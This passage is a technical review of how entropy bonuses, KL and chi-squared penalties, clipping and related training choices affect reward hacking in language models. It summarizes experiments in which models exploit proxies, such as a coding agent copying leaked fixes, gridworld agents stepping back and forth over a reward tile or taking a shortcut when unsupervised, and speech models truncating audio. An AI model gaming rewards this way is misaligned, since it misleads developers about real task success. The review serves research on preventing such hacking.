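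Developers therefore usually average entropy over the tokens of an answer, as *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) does in its definition of policy entropy. Both answers then have an entropy of 0.3 nats, so the longer one doesn't get a larger bonus just for its length.

Averaging entropy over tokens still leaves an incentive to write noisier text. If the averaged entropy is part of the reward, the model can raise it by adding filler. For example, adding 500 tokens of rambling at 1 nat each to a 1,000-token answer at 0.1 nats each would raise the average from 0.1 to 0.4 nats. A bonus in the loss doesn't directly reward the model for reaching such a passage, but it still makes the model less certain at every position it visits. Verma interprets the incoherent runs as a model increasing its bonus by becoming as uncertain as possible.

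Noise can also lengthen answers when the entropy bonus is in the loss. When entropy rose sharply in one of Shen's runs, answers grew longer and repeated the same reasoning without scoring better. A developer might mistake high entropy and long answers for thorough exploration, so it helps to read some of the answers.

### What moves entropy without a bonus

The clipping range has a large effect on entropy. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 times a token's old probability and leaves the lower limit at 0.8. This gives rare tokens that turn out well more room to gain probability. When Jin and colleagues made this change alone, entropy rose during training instead of collapsing. Reducing the lower limit to 0.72 made the collapse worse, because the probability of rare tokens in rejected answers could fall further.

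Giving rare tokens more room can raise entropy too much. In *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the higher limit caused an entropy spike between steps 10 and 80, followed by a plateau in performance. Entropy remained high, but the positions where the model was uncertain increasingly held formulaic words such as "so" and "let". They traced most of the rise to answers with negative advantages. They steadied entropy by changing only how GRPO computes advantages, replacing the group's mean reward with a quantile.

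Cui and colleagues act on the covariance directly. Clip-Cov blocks updates on a small fraction of the tokens with high covariance, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to such tokens. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running these methods in the training library verl, reports average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks for a 32-billion-parameter model. GRPO scored 45.8%, the higher clipping limit 47.2%, Clip-Cov 50.3% and KL-Cov 52.2%. The higher limit only delayed the collapse of Verma's agent, while adding Clip-Cov, with the entropy coefficient at zero, kept entropy between about 0.64 and 0.73 nats.

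Rounding errors can also lower entropy. Training software often stores log-probabilities in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can represent values near −5 only in steps of about 0.03. Petrenko and colleagues prove that this rounding makes the ratio w too large on average, because upward and downward errors balance in the logarithm but exponentiating magnifies the upward ones. As a result, tokens in good answers hit the upper limit too early and tokens in bad answers hit the lower limit too late. This is the opposite of DAPO's change, and it drives entropy down. Petrenko and colleagues use it to explain some instabilities reported in earlier work, so part of the collapse in those runs may have been caused by rounding. Keeping the model's outputs in full precision removes the bias.

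Several other settings also affect entropy. Jin and colleagues found that more updates per batch amplify an existing rise or fall in entropy, and that less varied training data usually leads to lower entropy. According to *STARE* (2026), raising the sampling temperature only delays entropy collapse. A later section covers how temperature affects exploitation.

Entropy can change even when the reward contains no information. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards decided by a coin flip. Entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it, even though clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. The covariance formula wrongly predicts no change, since random advantages are unrelated to probabilities, because it leaves out clipping and second-order effects. In their analysis of a choice between two options without clipping, random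 rewards lower entropy on average if the more likely option has a probability below 82%, and raise it if the probability is higher.

Accuracy had no fixed relationship to entropy in these runs either. Without clipping, a Llama model's score on mathematics problems rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of training on random rewards, then dropped sharply when its gradients exploded around step 150. Chen and colleagues conclude that entropy and performance have no deterministic causal relationship.

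### Entropy and hacking can move together for other reasons

Learning an exploit itself changes a policy's entropy. Suppose a coding agent can either copy a leaked fix or repair the bug, and at first copies 1% of the time. As training reinforces copying, the entropy of that choice rises until the agent copies half the time, then falls as copying becomes more common, returning to its starting value when the agent copies 99% of the time. Comparing only the start and end of training would show no change in entropy, even though the agent had almost stopped repairing the bug.

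A third factor can affect both entropy and reward hacking. Tighter clipping, for example, can preserve entropy and slow learning, so the policy may have more entropy and fewer exploits only because it has learned less. Rounding errors, repeated updates and narrow training data could create similar patterns. A correlation between entropy and hacking across runs that differ in these ways therefore doesn't show that entropy caused the difference. A test of the entropy bonus has to hold the clipping range, numerical precision, data and number of updates fixed.

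## Do entropy bonuses reduce reward hacking in language models?

A regularizer can lower a model's exploit rate by keeping the model from learning. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports an example with a KL penalty on coding tasks, where the grader accepted a test function written by the model itself as long as the function ran without an error. Without regularization, the trained model hacked the grader 49.8% of the time under its training prompt. A stronger KL penalty reduced this, but the model's accuracy then stayed within 3 points of its accuracy before training. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a stronger KL penalty lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1% and undid a reduction in hacking that training had achieved without it.

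Experiments that vary an entropy bonus in language models give little sign that it reduces exploitation without a similar cost.

### An entropy reward for summaries

In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to write short summaries from a dataset called TL;DR. The proxy reward r came from a reward model, which had learned to predict which of two summaries people prefer. Some runs subtracted a KL penalty from this reward and others added an entropy term:

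KL penalty: r(x,y) − β [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

Entropy reward: r(x,y) − (α/|y|) log π(y|x)

Here x is the text to summarize, y is the summary and |y| is its length in tokens. Dividing by the length stops the model from getting a larger bonus by writing more. The optimizer and the rest of the training code were the same for both kinds of run.

Çağatan and Akgün tried six entropy coefficients from 0.01 to 0.5, in more than 40 runs overall. They estimated the true reward using a win rate, which is how often GPT-4o-mini judged a model's summary better than a reference summary. The models always generated their most likely token during this evaluation, so random sampling alone can't explain a low win rate.

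| Model | Entropy reward, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy reward, lower learning rates | KL penalty, learning rate 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Overoptimized | Stable at 10⁻⁷ | Stable |
| 2.8B | Overoptimized | Overoptimized at 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Stable |
| 6.9B | Overoptimized | Stable at 10⁻⁷ | Stable |

At the higher learning rate, no entropy coefficient prevented overoptimization. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, the 1B model improved on its starting win rate, but it did about as well with the coefficient set to zero, so the low learning rate kept training stable without help from the entropy reward. The 2.8B model did not beat the model it started from at any of the six coefficients.

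The entropy bonus also shrank over time in the stable runs and grew in the overoptimized ones, the opposite of what the proposal would predict. A developer watching only entropy might have mistaken the failing runs for the safer ones.

These results don't show what the overoptimized models were doing. A model whose entropy rises while its win rate falls might be exploiting the reward model or writing noise that earns the entropy bonus. Distinguishing the two would require reading the summaries or checking whether the reward model's score, excluding the bonus, was still rising.

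The two regularizers also differed in strength. The KL coefficient was 0.05 per nat, counted over the whole summary, while the entropy coefficient was divided by the summary's length. For a summary of the maximum 53 tokens, the largest entropy coefficient is 0.5/53, or about 0.009 per nat, less than a fifth of the KL coefficient. The smallest is about 0.0002. A stronger bonus seems unlikely to have helped the failing runs, though, since their entropy bonus was already increasing as they got worse.

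### Nothing pulls the policy back to sensible text

Çağatan and Akgün attribute the failures to how the entropy reward acts when the policy drifts. A KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy, so it pulls the policy back. The entropy reward instead grows when the model writes text to which it assigns low probability, so it rewards drifting into strange text. At α = 0.5, a summary that averages 1 nat of surprise per token gets a bonus of 0.5, and one that averages 4 nats per token gets 2.

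The entropy objective pulls a model toward the Boltzmann policy, but for text that policy may produce mostly gibberish. The pull therefore doesn't protect a model that started out writing good summaries.

To check this explanation, Çağatan and Akgün measured how far the policy moved in each update, using the KL divergence between successive policies. The steps stayed bounded with the KL penalty but kept growing with the entropy reward, even in runs that looked healthy early on and despite much lower learning rates. Even when they tightened the clipping range for the 2.8B model from 0.2 to 0.0001, the steps still grew until the model overoptimized.

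*Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) adds that raising entropy is much less stable than lowering it, because raising it amplifies a vast number of near-zero probabilities, while lowering it drives them toward zero.

### Rewarding low entropy instead

Çağatan and Akgün then reversed the sign of the entropy term, which rewarded the model for writing text to which it assigned high probability. They kept the optimizer, the learning rates and the rest of the setup unchanged. If adding any reward term at all was enough to make training unstable, the reversed term should have done so too.

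At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where every entropy bonus had failed, the reversed term kept the 1B model stable at coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1. At 0.05, its win rate was competitive with the KL penalty's. A coefficient of 0.01 restrained the model too little, and coefficients of 0.2 or more stalled its improvement.

Çağatan and Akgün conclude that the entropy term itself contributes to the instability. The result for the coefficient of 0.01 suggests a weaker conclusion, because a term that small is close to no regularization. The 1B model would probably have overoptimized at this learning rate without any entropy term. If so, the bonus failed to prevent overoptimization but didn't necessarily cause it.

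The reversed term didn't work for the 2.8B model. Coefficients below 0.05 stopped the proxy reward from improving, and coefficients of 0.1 or more eventually led to overoptimization. This is roughly the opposite of the 1B pattern, in which larger coefficients restrained the model more.

A reward for low entropy doesn't tie the model to a fixed reference model either. Early in training, the text a model considers likely resembles what it wrote before reinforcement learning, so the term may act somewhat like a KL penalty. But once the model is confident in an exploit, the exploit earns the full bonus. Training can also collapse, as *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found in coding experiments that used the model's own token entropy as the reward. A KL penalty did not prevent the collapse.

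Çağatan and Akgün acknowledge several limits of their study of summaries. They ran each setting only once, on one task and one family of models, with an AI judge instead of people. They tried to add a second dataset but couldn't get stable baselines on it. With only one run per setting, chance could partly explain why the 2.8B model was unstable at a learning rate where the 1B and 6.9B models were stable. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the 2.8B model's failure at all six coefficients. No experiment added a restoring force to the entropy reward while keeping everything else the same, so the evidence for the mechanism is still correlational.

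### The same objective on fixed data

Maximum-entropy training seems to work better offline, when the model learns from a fixed set of human preferences instead of generating new text to be scored. Çağatan and Akgün show that SimPO (simple preference optimization), a popular offline method, follows from the maximum-entropy objective.

Each item in the data has a prompt, a chosen response y₊ and a rejected response y₋. A standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, relates such choices to rewards:

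P(y₊ is preferred) = σ(r(y₊) − r(y₋)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If π is the Boltzmann policy for the reward r, then r(y) = α log π(y) + α log Z. The term α log Z is the same for both responses, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other:

P(y₊ is preferred) = σ(α log π(y₊) − α log π(y₋)).

The right side contains only the policy. A developer can therefore adjust the policy until it predicts the recorded preferences, with no reward model and no reference policy. SimPO makes two further changes, dividing each log-probability by the length of its response and requiring the chosen response to win by a margin γ. Its loss is

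−log σ( (α/|y₊|) log π(y₊) − (α/|y₋|) log π(y₋) − γ ).

Neither change follows from the maximum-entropy objective. Çağatan and Akgün describe both as practical fixes.

According to the derivation, online and offline training aim for the same kind of policy by different methods. In online training, the model writes new text, and the entropy term rewards unlikely text. SimPO's loss compares only responses already in the data, so the model gets no reward for inventing strange ones and can't discover and reinforce an exploit by trial and error.

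Çağatan and Akgün suggest that SimPO's fixed margin also partly substitutes for a reference policy. DPO (direct preference optimization), the corresponding method for the KL-penalized objective, includes the reference policy's log-probability gap between the two responses. When they trained a 1B model with DPO, the average gap stayed within a fairly narrow range, much like a fixed margin.

Offline training can also lead to overoptimization. When Çağatan and Akgün trained the 1B model with SimPO at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, it overoptimized at every margin they tried, and more so at larger margins. At 2 × 10⁻⁷, SimPO did well. The online entropy runs on the same model also failed at 10⁻⁶ and were stable at 10⁻⁷. For this model, then, the learning rate mattered more than whether training was online or offline. The evidence for a difference between online and offline training comes mainly from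 the 2.8B model's online failures and SimPO's good results elsewhere.

### A guarantee that uses weighted entropy

In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) proved a guarantee against one kind of reward hacking for a method whose objective includes entropy. They studied flaws that arise by chance in offline preference data. Suppose a dataset covers a good response well but compares a bad one only once. If the reward gap between them is 1, the bad response has a 27% chance of winning that comparison under the Bradley–Terry model. If it wins, a method that treats the result as reliable will raise the bad response's probability. Rashidinejad and Tian built an example with three possible responses in which DPO, SimPO and two similar methods end up well below the best policy with a probability of about 10% or more.

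Their method, POWER, uses weighted entropy, H_w(π) = −Σ w(y) π(y) log π(y), in which each response has its own weight w(y). The policy π maximizes, and an adversary that picks the reward function r minimizes,

L(r) + η ( E_π[r] − E_π′[r] + α H_w(π) ).

L(r) measures how badly r fits the recorded preferences, and π′ is a baseline policy, such as the distribution of chosen responses. The adversary chooses a reward function that fits the data reasonably well but makes the policy score poorly relative to π′. It can vary the reward most on responses that the data rarely cover, so the policy does best by favoring responses that the data cover well.

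The guarantee compares the trained policy with any competing policy π that the data cover well. With N comparisons and some constant factors left out,

J(trained policy) ≥ J(π) − (K + H_w(π)) / √N,

where J is the average true reward and K depends on the coverage, the range of the rewards and the complexity of the set of reward functions. The theorem assumes that this set is bounded, not too complex and contains the true reward. It also assumes that the preferences come from the true reward through the Bradley–Terry model. If the people who label the data consistently prefer flattery, the data violate this last assumption, and the guarantee says nothing about a model that learns to flatter. Rashidinejad and Tian leave the interplay between statistical errors and reward misspecification to future work.

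The method's protection doesn't come from entropy, even though its name stands for preference optimization via weighted entropy robust rewards. In the bound, entropy only weakens the guarantee. The theorem also sets α to 1/√N, which is 0.01 for 10,000 comparisons and shrinks as the data grow. Rashidinejad and Tian use the entropy term to turn the two-player problem into a single optimization and to get a bound that, unlike the one for a KL penalty, doesn't grow with the distance between the competing policy and the initial model. Weighting each response by 1/|y| also keeps the entropy term in the bound from growing in proportion to the response's length.

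Entropy without the adversary isn't enough in the three-response example either. In the practical version of POWER, the adversary's effect becomes an extra term, weighted by η, that raises the likelihood of the chosen responses. When η is zero and the responses have equal length, the loss reduces to SimPO without a margin, which is one of the methods that fail, even though SimPO already corresponds to maximum-entropy training. The proof that POWER finds the best policy in this example requires η to exceed a threshold.

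POWER still fails when chance makes a good response look bad. Rashidinejad and Tian therefore added dynamic labels, which weaken the updates from rarely compared pairs so that the model stays near its initial preferences there. They tested the combination, POWER-DL, on Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which an AI judges chat responses. In the "existing" columns the preference data came from elsewhere, and in the "own" columns the initial model wrote the responses.

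| Method | HelpSteer2, existing | HelpSteer2, own | UltraFeedback, existing | UltraFeedback, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 8.0% | 33.4% | 4.8% | 33.4% |
| DPO | 18.5% | 40.9% | 22.5% | 44.2% |
| SimPO | 25.4% | 43.2% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| POWER | 29.6% | 43.5% | 23.7% | 46.9% |
| POWER-DL | 31.5% | 47.2% | 27.0% | 49.0% |

POWER-DL had the highest win rate of any method in all four settings. It also maintained or improved scores on a set of grade-school math problems, while SimPO sometimes made the model much worse at them. The POWER-DL models had clearly learned something useful, so weak training can't explain their good results. Without dynamic labels, POWER beat SimPO by about 4 points in two settings and roughly tied with it in the other two. But Rashidinejad and Tian didn't measure an exploit rate, and the methods they compared differ in several ways, so the results don't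 isolate the effect of entropy.

### A sharper target in speech synthesis

A study of synthetic speech offers better evidence that a more random target can reduce hacking. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets*, trained a language model that reads text aloud by generating audio tokens. The model sometimes skipped, repeated or mispronounced words, and it tended to do so when its next-token entropy was high. Their method, GOAT, therefore trains the model to favor token sequences that the original model considered likely. The target probability of a sequence y is proportional to

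p(y)^(1/T),

where p is the original model's probability and T is the reward temperature. This is the Boltzmann policy for a reward of log p(y), with T as the entropy coefficient. At T = 1 the target equals the original model, and a lower T makes it sharper.

In this task, the model hacked the reward by producing abruptly shortened token sequences, which cut off the audio. Liu and colleagues report that lowering T makes this much more likely.

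The number of possible sequences can explain why. Suppose that a full reading takes 200 tokens with 0.2 nats of entropy each, so there are about e⁴⁰ typical readings, each with probability e⁻⁴⁰. Suppose also that the original model stops after only 20 tokens once in 10,000 attempts. There are only about e⁴ of these short sequences, but each has a probability of about e⁻¹³, much higher than that of any one full reading. At T = 1, full readings are still far more common because there are so many of them. Raising every probability to the power 1/T, with T below 1, favors the individually likely sequences, so the share of cut-off readings grows from 0.01% at T = 1 to about 3% at T = 0.825 and 72% at T = 0.725. Entropy helps in this example because honest outputs greatly outnumber exploits, as in the earlier analysis of Boltzmann policies.

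Liu and colleagues lowered T gradually from 1 to a minimum during training and compared five minimum values. The table shows the percentage of words in English test sentences that a speech recognizer got wrong, for three successive saved models. For runs that ended in hacking, these are the last three saved before the hacking took hold.

| Minimum T | Third-to-last | Second-to-last | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
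| 0.925 | 3.24 | 3.22 | 3.05 |
| 0.875 | 2.57 | 2.68 | 2.83 |
| 0.825 | 2.27 | 2.17 | 2.16 |
| 0.775 | 2.16 | 2.29 | 2.86 |
| 0.725 | 2.59 | 2.14 | 2.70 |

At 0.925, training was very stable, but the model kept more of its errors. At the two lowest values, training became unstable and hacking began early. The lowest final error rate, at 0.825, was far below the original model's 7.1% with ordinary random sampling. A higher T therefore reduced exploitation partly by reducing learning, and the benefit to the true reward peaked at an intermediate value, as it does in the thousand-answer example.

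Liu and colleagues describe when hacking occurred but don't report how often the audio was cut off, so we can't tell how the exploit rate varied with T. One of their tests also gave contrary evidence. When they trained at the minimum T from the start instead of decreasing it gradually, training looked more stable, although the final error rate was worse at 2.75%. Hacking also occurred early when the learning rate was too high or stayed high for too long, which is consistent with the sensitivity to learning rate in the summarization runs.

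GOAT's reward is also unusual because it measures only the probability the original model assigned to a sequence. By construction, there were many full readings, and each was unlikely. This need not be true when the reward comes from a reward model or a set of coding tests.

### Agents in small grid worlds

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested entropy bonuses on agents that act over many steps. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of simple environments for studying unsafe behavior, into text. On each step, the model receives a grid of symbols, reasons about it and moves one square. The observed reward is the proxy reward, and the hidden reward is the true reward. The prompts don't explain the goal.

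In the Boat Race environment, the agent should complete laps of a circuit. It earns observed reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, so it can also earn reward by stepping back and forth over a single arrow without completing laps. In Absent Supervisor, the agent is punished for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, but it should avoid the shortcut either way.

Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, with GRPO. All four learned to exploit both environments. In Absent Supervisor, the 14B model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. The gap was wider in Boat Race:

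| Boat Race | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | −24.2 | −23.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | about 22 | about 0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, with no training on the task | 24.1 | 48.4 |

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking by comparing the trained policy with the base policy. The hidden reward rose during training, so this wouldn't count as reward hacking under their definition. But the trained model was collecting reward by stepping back and forth, while a much larger model completed laps without any training on the task.

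Çağatan and Zhao then added an entropy bonus. At a coefficient of 0.01, five to ten times what the language model developers in the previous section used, the models still converged on the same exploits. At 0.1, training broke down. The models wrote incoherent text, and the reward swung erratically at large negative values. This larger bonus reduced exploitation only by destroying the models' ability to act. Çağatan and Zhao didn't test coefficients between 0.01 and 0.1, and they give no separate scores for either setting.

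Boat Race should have been a good setting for an entropy bonus to help. The large model earned about as much observed reward by completing laps as the trained model did by stepping back and forth, so the exploit had no large advantage for the bonus to overcome. The agent only had to find the laps and keep completing them. Entropy helped in similar situations with simulated robots, where better exploration got agents past a local optimum.

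Çağatan and Zhao argue that randomness in individual tokens is the wrong kind of exploration for this task. Completing a lap requires keeping to one direction for many moves. If an agent continues forward 10% of the time and otherwise turns back, it makes eight forward moves in a row about once in 100 million attempts. GRPO compared only four attempts at a time in these runs, so it had no laps to reinforce. Much of the added randomness may also have changed the wording of the model's reasoning but not its moves.

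Two other remedies, crediting individual steps and giving the agent a longer record of its past moves, led to the same exploit in Absent Supervisor. A prompt that encouraged exploration also failed, because the agent explored more at first but settled on the shortcut once it found it.

### Less exploitation at the same entropy

A small experiment with GPT-2 shows that exploitation can fall without any rise in entropy. *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF*, a write-up of an individual research project, describes a reward that measured how positive a text sounded, normally up to about 0.5, but gave 1.0 to any text containing the word "Nietzsche". The project compared 50 models trained in the usual way with 50 trained by a modified algorithm. At each position, the modified algorithm makes the model's most likely token less likely if that token would bring a disproportionately large gain in reward.

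The bonus word appeared in 85% of the texts from the ordinary models and 26% of those from the modified ones. The two groups scored about the same for sentiment when the bonus word was ignored, so the modified models hadn't simply learned less. Entropy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but the modified models stayed much closer to the pretrained model in KL divergence. The models were small, the flaw was artificial, and overusing one word barely lowered the sentiment score used to measure true reward.

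## Why does staying close to a reference model differ from staying random?

In Çağatan and Akgün's summarization runs, a KL penalty kept the Pythia models stable at a learning rate where every entropy bonus failed. An entropy bonus is also equivalent to a KL penalty, as the first section noted, but the two use different reference policies. The bonus uses a policy that chooses uniformly at random, while the penalty usually uses the model before reinforcement learning.

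### An entropy bonus pulls toward noise

With n possible actions, the uniform policy U gives each one a probability of 1/n, so

KL(π‖U) = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / (1/n)) = log n + Σ π(a) log π(a) = log n − H(π).

There are n = 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, so the highest possible entropy, log n, is about 1,151 nats. A model that averages 0.3 nats per token has only 30 nats of entropy over such a text, as much as a uniform choice among ten trillion texts. Nearly all possible texts are gibberish, so the other 1,121 nats that the model could gain would come almost entirely from writing gibberish.

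If the reference policy is the model that training starts from, the KL penalty is zero at first and grows only as reinforcement learning changes the model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that developers usually add the reward model's score at the end of the answer and subtract a penalty of β (log π − log π_ref) at each token.

### The thousand answers with a good reference

The best policy under a KL penalty follows from the same derivation as the Boltzmann policy. Each action starts from its reference probability instead of an equal share:

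π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β).

In the thousand-answer example, suppose a reference model assigns 50% probability to honest answers, 0.1% to the exploit and 49.9% to useless answers. The proxy rewards are still 1, 2 and 0. At β = 0.5, the weights are 0.5 · e² = 3.69 for honest answers, 0.001 · e⁴ = 0.055 for the exploit and 0.499 for useless answers. The table shows the resulting shares and, for comparison, the honest share under an entropy bonus of the same strength.

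| β | Honest | Exploit | Useless | Honest, with an entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 98% | 0.0001% | 0.05% |
| 0.3 | 91.6% | 5.1% | 3.3% | 13.6% |
| 0.5 | 87.0% | 1.3% | 11.7% | 6.6% |
| 1 | 72.9% | 0.4% | 26.7% | 2.7% |

The exploit has a probability of 0.1% under both this reference and uniform choice among a thousand answers. The whole improvement comes from honest answers, which have a probability of 1% under uniform choice and 50% under the reference. The best possible honest share rises from 13.7% to 91.8%, reached at β ≈ 0.32. The lower bound on the true reward described in an earlier section also holds when the reference policy replaces the uniform one. At β = 0.3, the bound rises from 0.042 to 0.64.

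A weak penalty still doesn't prevent the exploit. A policy that always picks the exploit is log(1/0.001) = 6.9 nats from the reference, and one that always answers honestly is 0.7 nats away. At β = 0.1, the penalties are 0.69 and 0.07 points. Before the penalty, the exploit earns 2 points and honest answers earn 1, so the exploit still scores higher, 1.31 to 0.93.

If a policy always picks an exploit, its KL divergence from the reference model grows only with the logarithm of the exploit's rarity under that model. If the reference model picked the exploit once in a million attempts instead of once in a thousand, the divergence would only double, to 13.8 nats. At β = 0.1, that would reduce the exploit's share to about 4%, but a proxy reward of 3 would bring it back to nearly 100%.

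In this case, true reward rises and then falls as the penalty weakens. Khalaf and colleagues say that as a policy moves away from its reference, true reward may instead rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise.

### When the exploit and the honest answer earn the same

For many coding tasks, the proxy reward is 1 for passing the tests and 0 otherwise. A copied fix and a genuine repair earn the same reward, so the optimal KL-penalized policy multiplies their probabilities under the reference model by the same factor, exp(r/β). Suppose the reference model copies the fix in 2% of attempts and repairs the bug in 8%. Under the optimal policy, one in five successful attempts is a copy, whatever the value of β.

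*Wrong the Same Way* therefore warns that a KL penalty can have a drawback. It keeps the model close to the reference model's mix of honest and dishonest successes, which helps only if training would otherwise reach a worse mix. In the experiment described in the previous section, training without a strong penalty reached a better mix.

An entropy bonus would instead divide the successes according to how many ways there are to produce each kind, and the resulting mix could be better or worse than the reference model's. The reference model's practical advantage is that a developer can measure its mix before training by sampling attempts and reading them.

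### What KL penalties have done in experiments

An early test found that penalizing distance from the reference model had little benefit beyond stopping training sooner. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for the true reward and trained smaller reward models on its judgments to serve as proxies. As reinforcement learning on these proxies moved a GPT-3 model away from its starting point, its score from the larger reward model first rose and then fell.

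Gao and colleagues then varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL distance from the starting model, the true score was about the same with and without a penalty. The penalty only made the policy settle closer to the starting model, which stopping an unpenalized run early would also have done. Penalized runs reached a higher proxy score at the same distance, so the gap between proxy and true score was wider. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

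KL may be a poor measure of how hard a policy is optimizing. A policy can move far from its reference in ways unrelated to the reward, and a small, targeted change can alter its behavior a lot. Token entropy has the same weakness.

A more recent experiment had results consistent with theirs. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to score well with an AI judge, using KL coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. A stronger judge not used in training found similar reward hacking at every setting. Some developers have dropped the KL penalty. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), GRPO originally included the penalty, but newer projects such as GLM-4.5 and Olmo sometimes leave it out.

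Where a developer applies the penalty may matter as much as its size. Besides the ordinary KL penalty, *The Persona Hierarchy Model* describes training the model under a task-specific prompt while penalizing only changes in its responses under its default prompt. This suppressed hacking in every test and kept the gain in accuracy.

### Rare answers with enormous scores

A KL penalty can fail even when it keeps the policy extremely close to the reference. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for proxy rewards with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0.

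Their proof takes the answers whose reward exceeds a threshold t and raises their combined probability to c/t, where c is the desired gain. These answers are worth at least t each, so they add about c or more to the average proxy reward. The KL divergence from the reference is roughly

(c/t) log( (c/t) / P(reward > t) ).

As t grows, c/t shrinks. The logarithm grows, but more slowly than t for a heavy-tailed distribution, so the product approaches zero.

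Suppose the reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³ under the reference policy. Raising the probability of rewards above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds 15 points to the average reward and produces a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference. Raising the probability of rewards above a million to one in 100,000 also adds 15 points, but produces a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the tail is instead exponential, with probability e^(−x), raising the probabilities to the same levels adds about 10 points in each case and produces a divergence of about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that for light-tailed rewards in general, a policy very close to the reference can increase the average reward only slightly.

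A policy of this kind behaves like the reference model nearly all the time but occasionally produces an output that the proxy reward extremely overrates. Its true reward therefore stays about the same as the reference model's, and the enormous gain in proxy reward comes from these errors. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although training fails to improve the policy rather than making it worse. They note that such a policy is only one of many that score well, so training may not find it.

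The entropy bound from the section on guarantees fails in the same situation because its error term becomes infinite. The problem doesn't arise when the proxy reward is bounded, so the theorem doesn't apply to a coding agent that earns a reward of 1 for passing the tests.

Kwa and colleagues conclude that if the proxy's error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Without independence, this can fail. In their example, the proxy is right on average at every level of true reward, but its errors are large for mediocre answers and zero for very good and very bad ones. The highest proxy scores then go to mediocre answers with large positive errors, so strong selection brings the true reward back to average.

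To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two reward models. They also used the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores were mostly close to a normal distribution, which is light-tailed, though Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 points. The search didn't cover every sequence, so heavier tails may exist.

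These measurements suggest that heavy tails don't explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the more likely cause is that the reward model's errors depend on the true reward, for example when features it overrates also make an answer worse.

### Penalizing visits instead of actions

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as a case where a proxy tracks the true reward under a reference policy but stops doing so under optimization. In their traffic simulation, for example, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers, and the proxy is average speed. The trained cars block the highway on-ramps, which keeps highway traffic fast but leaves everyone on the ramps waiting.

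This definition leads to a guarantee. Let μ(s,a) be the share of its time that a policy spends taking action a in situation s, with later steps counting for less. The chi-squared divergence between the trained policy and the reference is

χ² = Σ μ_π(s,a)² / μ_ref(s,a) − 1.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, if r is the correlation and the trained policy visits nothing that the reference policy never visits, then

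gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) [ gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) χ²) ],

with each gain measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder with variance 1 − r². Moving from one policy to another can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ², which limits how much of the proxy gain can come from the remainder.

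In the thousand-answer example with the good reference, the correlation is 0.992, so the theorem suggests subtracting 0.063 · √χ² from the average proxy reward. The policy that maximizes this objective answers honestly 98% of the time and picks the exploit 2% of the time, which is better than any KL penalty can achieve. Its true reward is guaranteed to be at least 0.947, close to the actual 0.980.

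The chi-squared penalty works better here because it grows much faster than KL as the exploit becomes rarer under the reference. If the reference picks the exploit once in a thousand attempts, a policy that always picks it has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats and a √χ² of 31.6. At once in a million attempts, KL is 13.8 nats and √χ² is about 1,000. For the same reason, the heavy-tailed construction fails under the chi-squared penalty, as long as the errors have a finite variance. In the example with probability 1/x³, moving the threshold from 1,000 to a million lowers KL from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats but raises √χ² from about 316 to 10,000.

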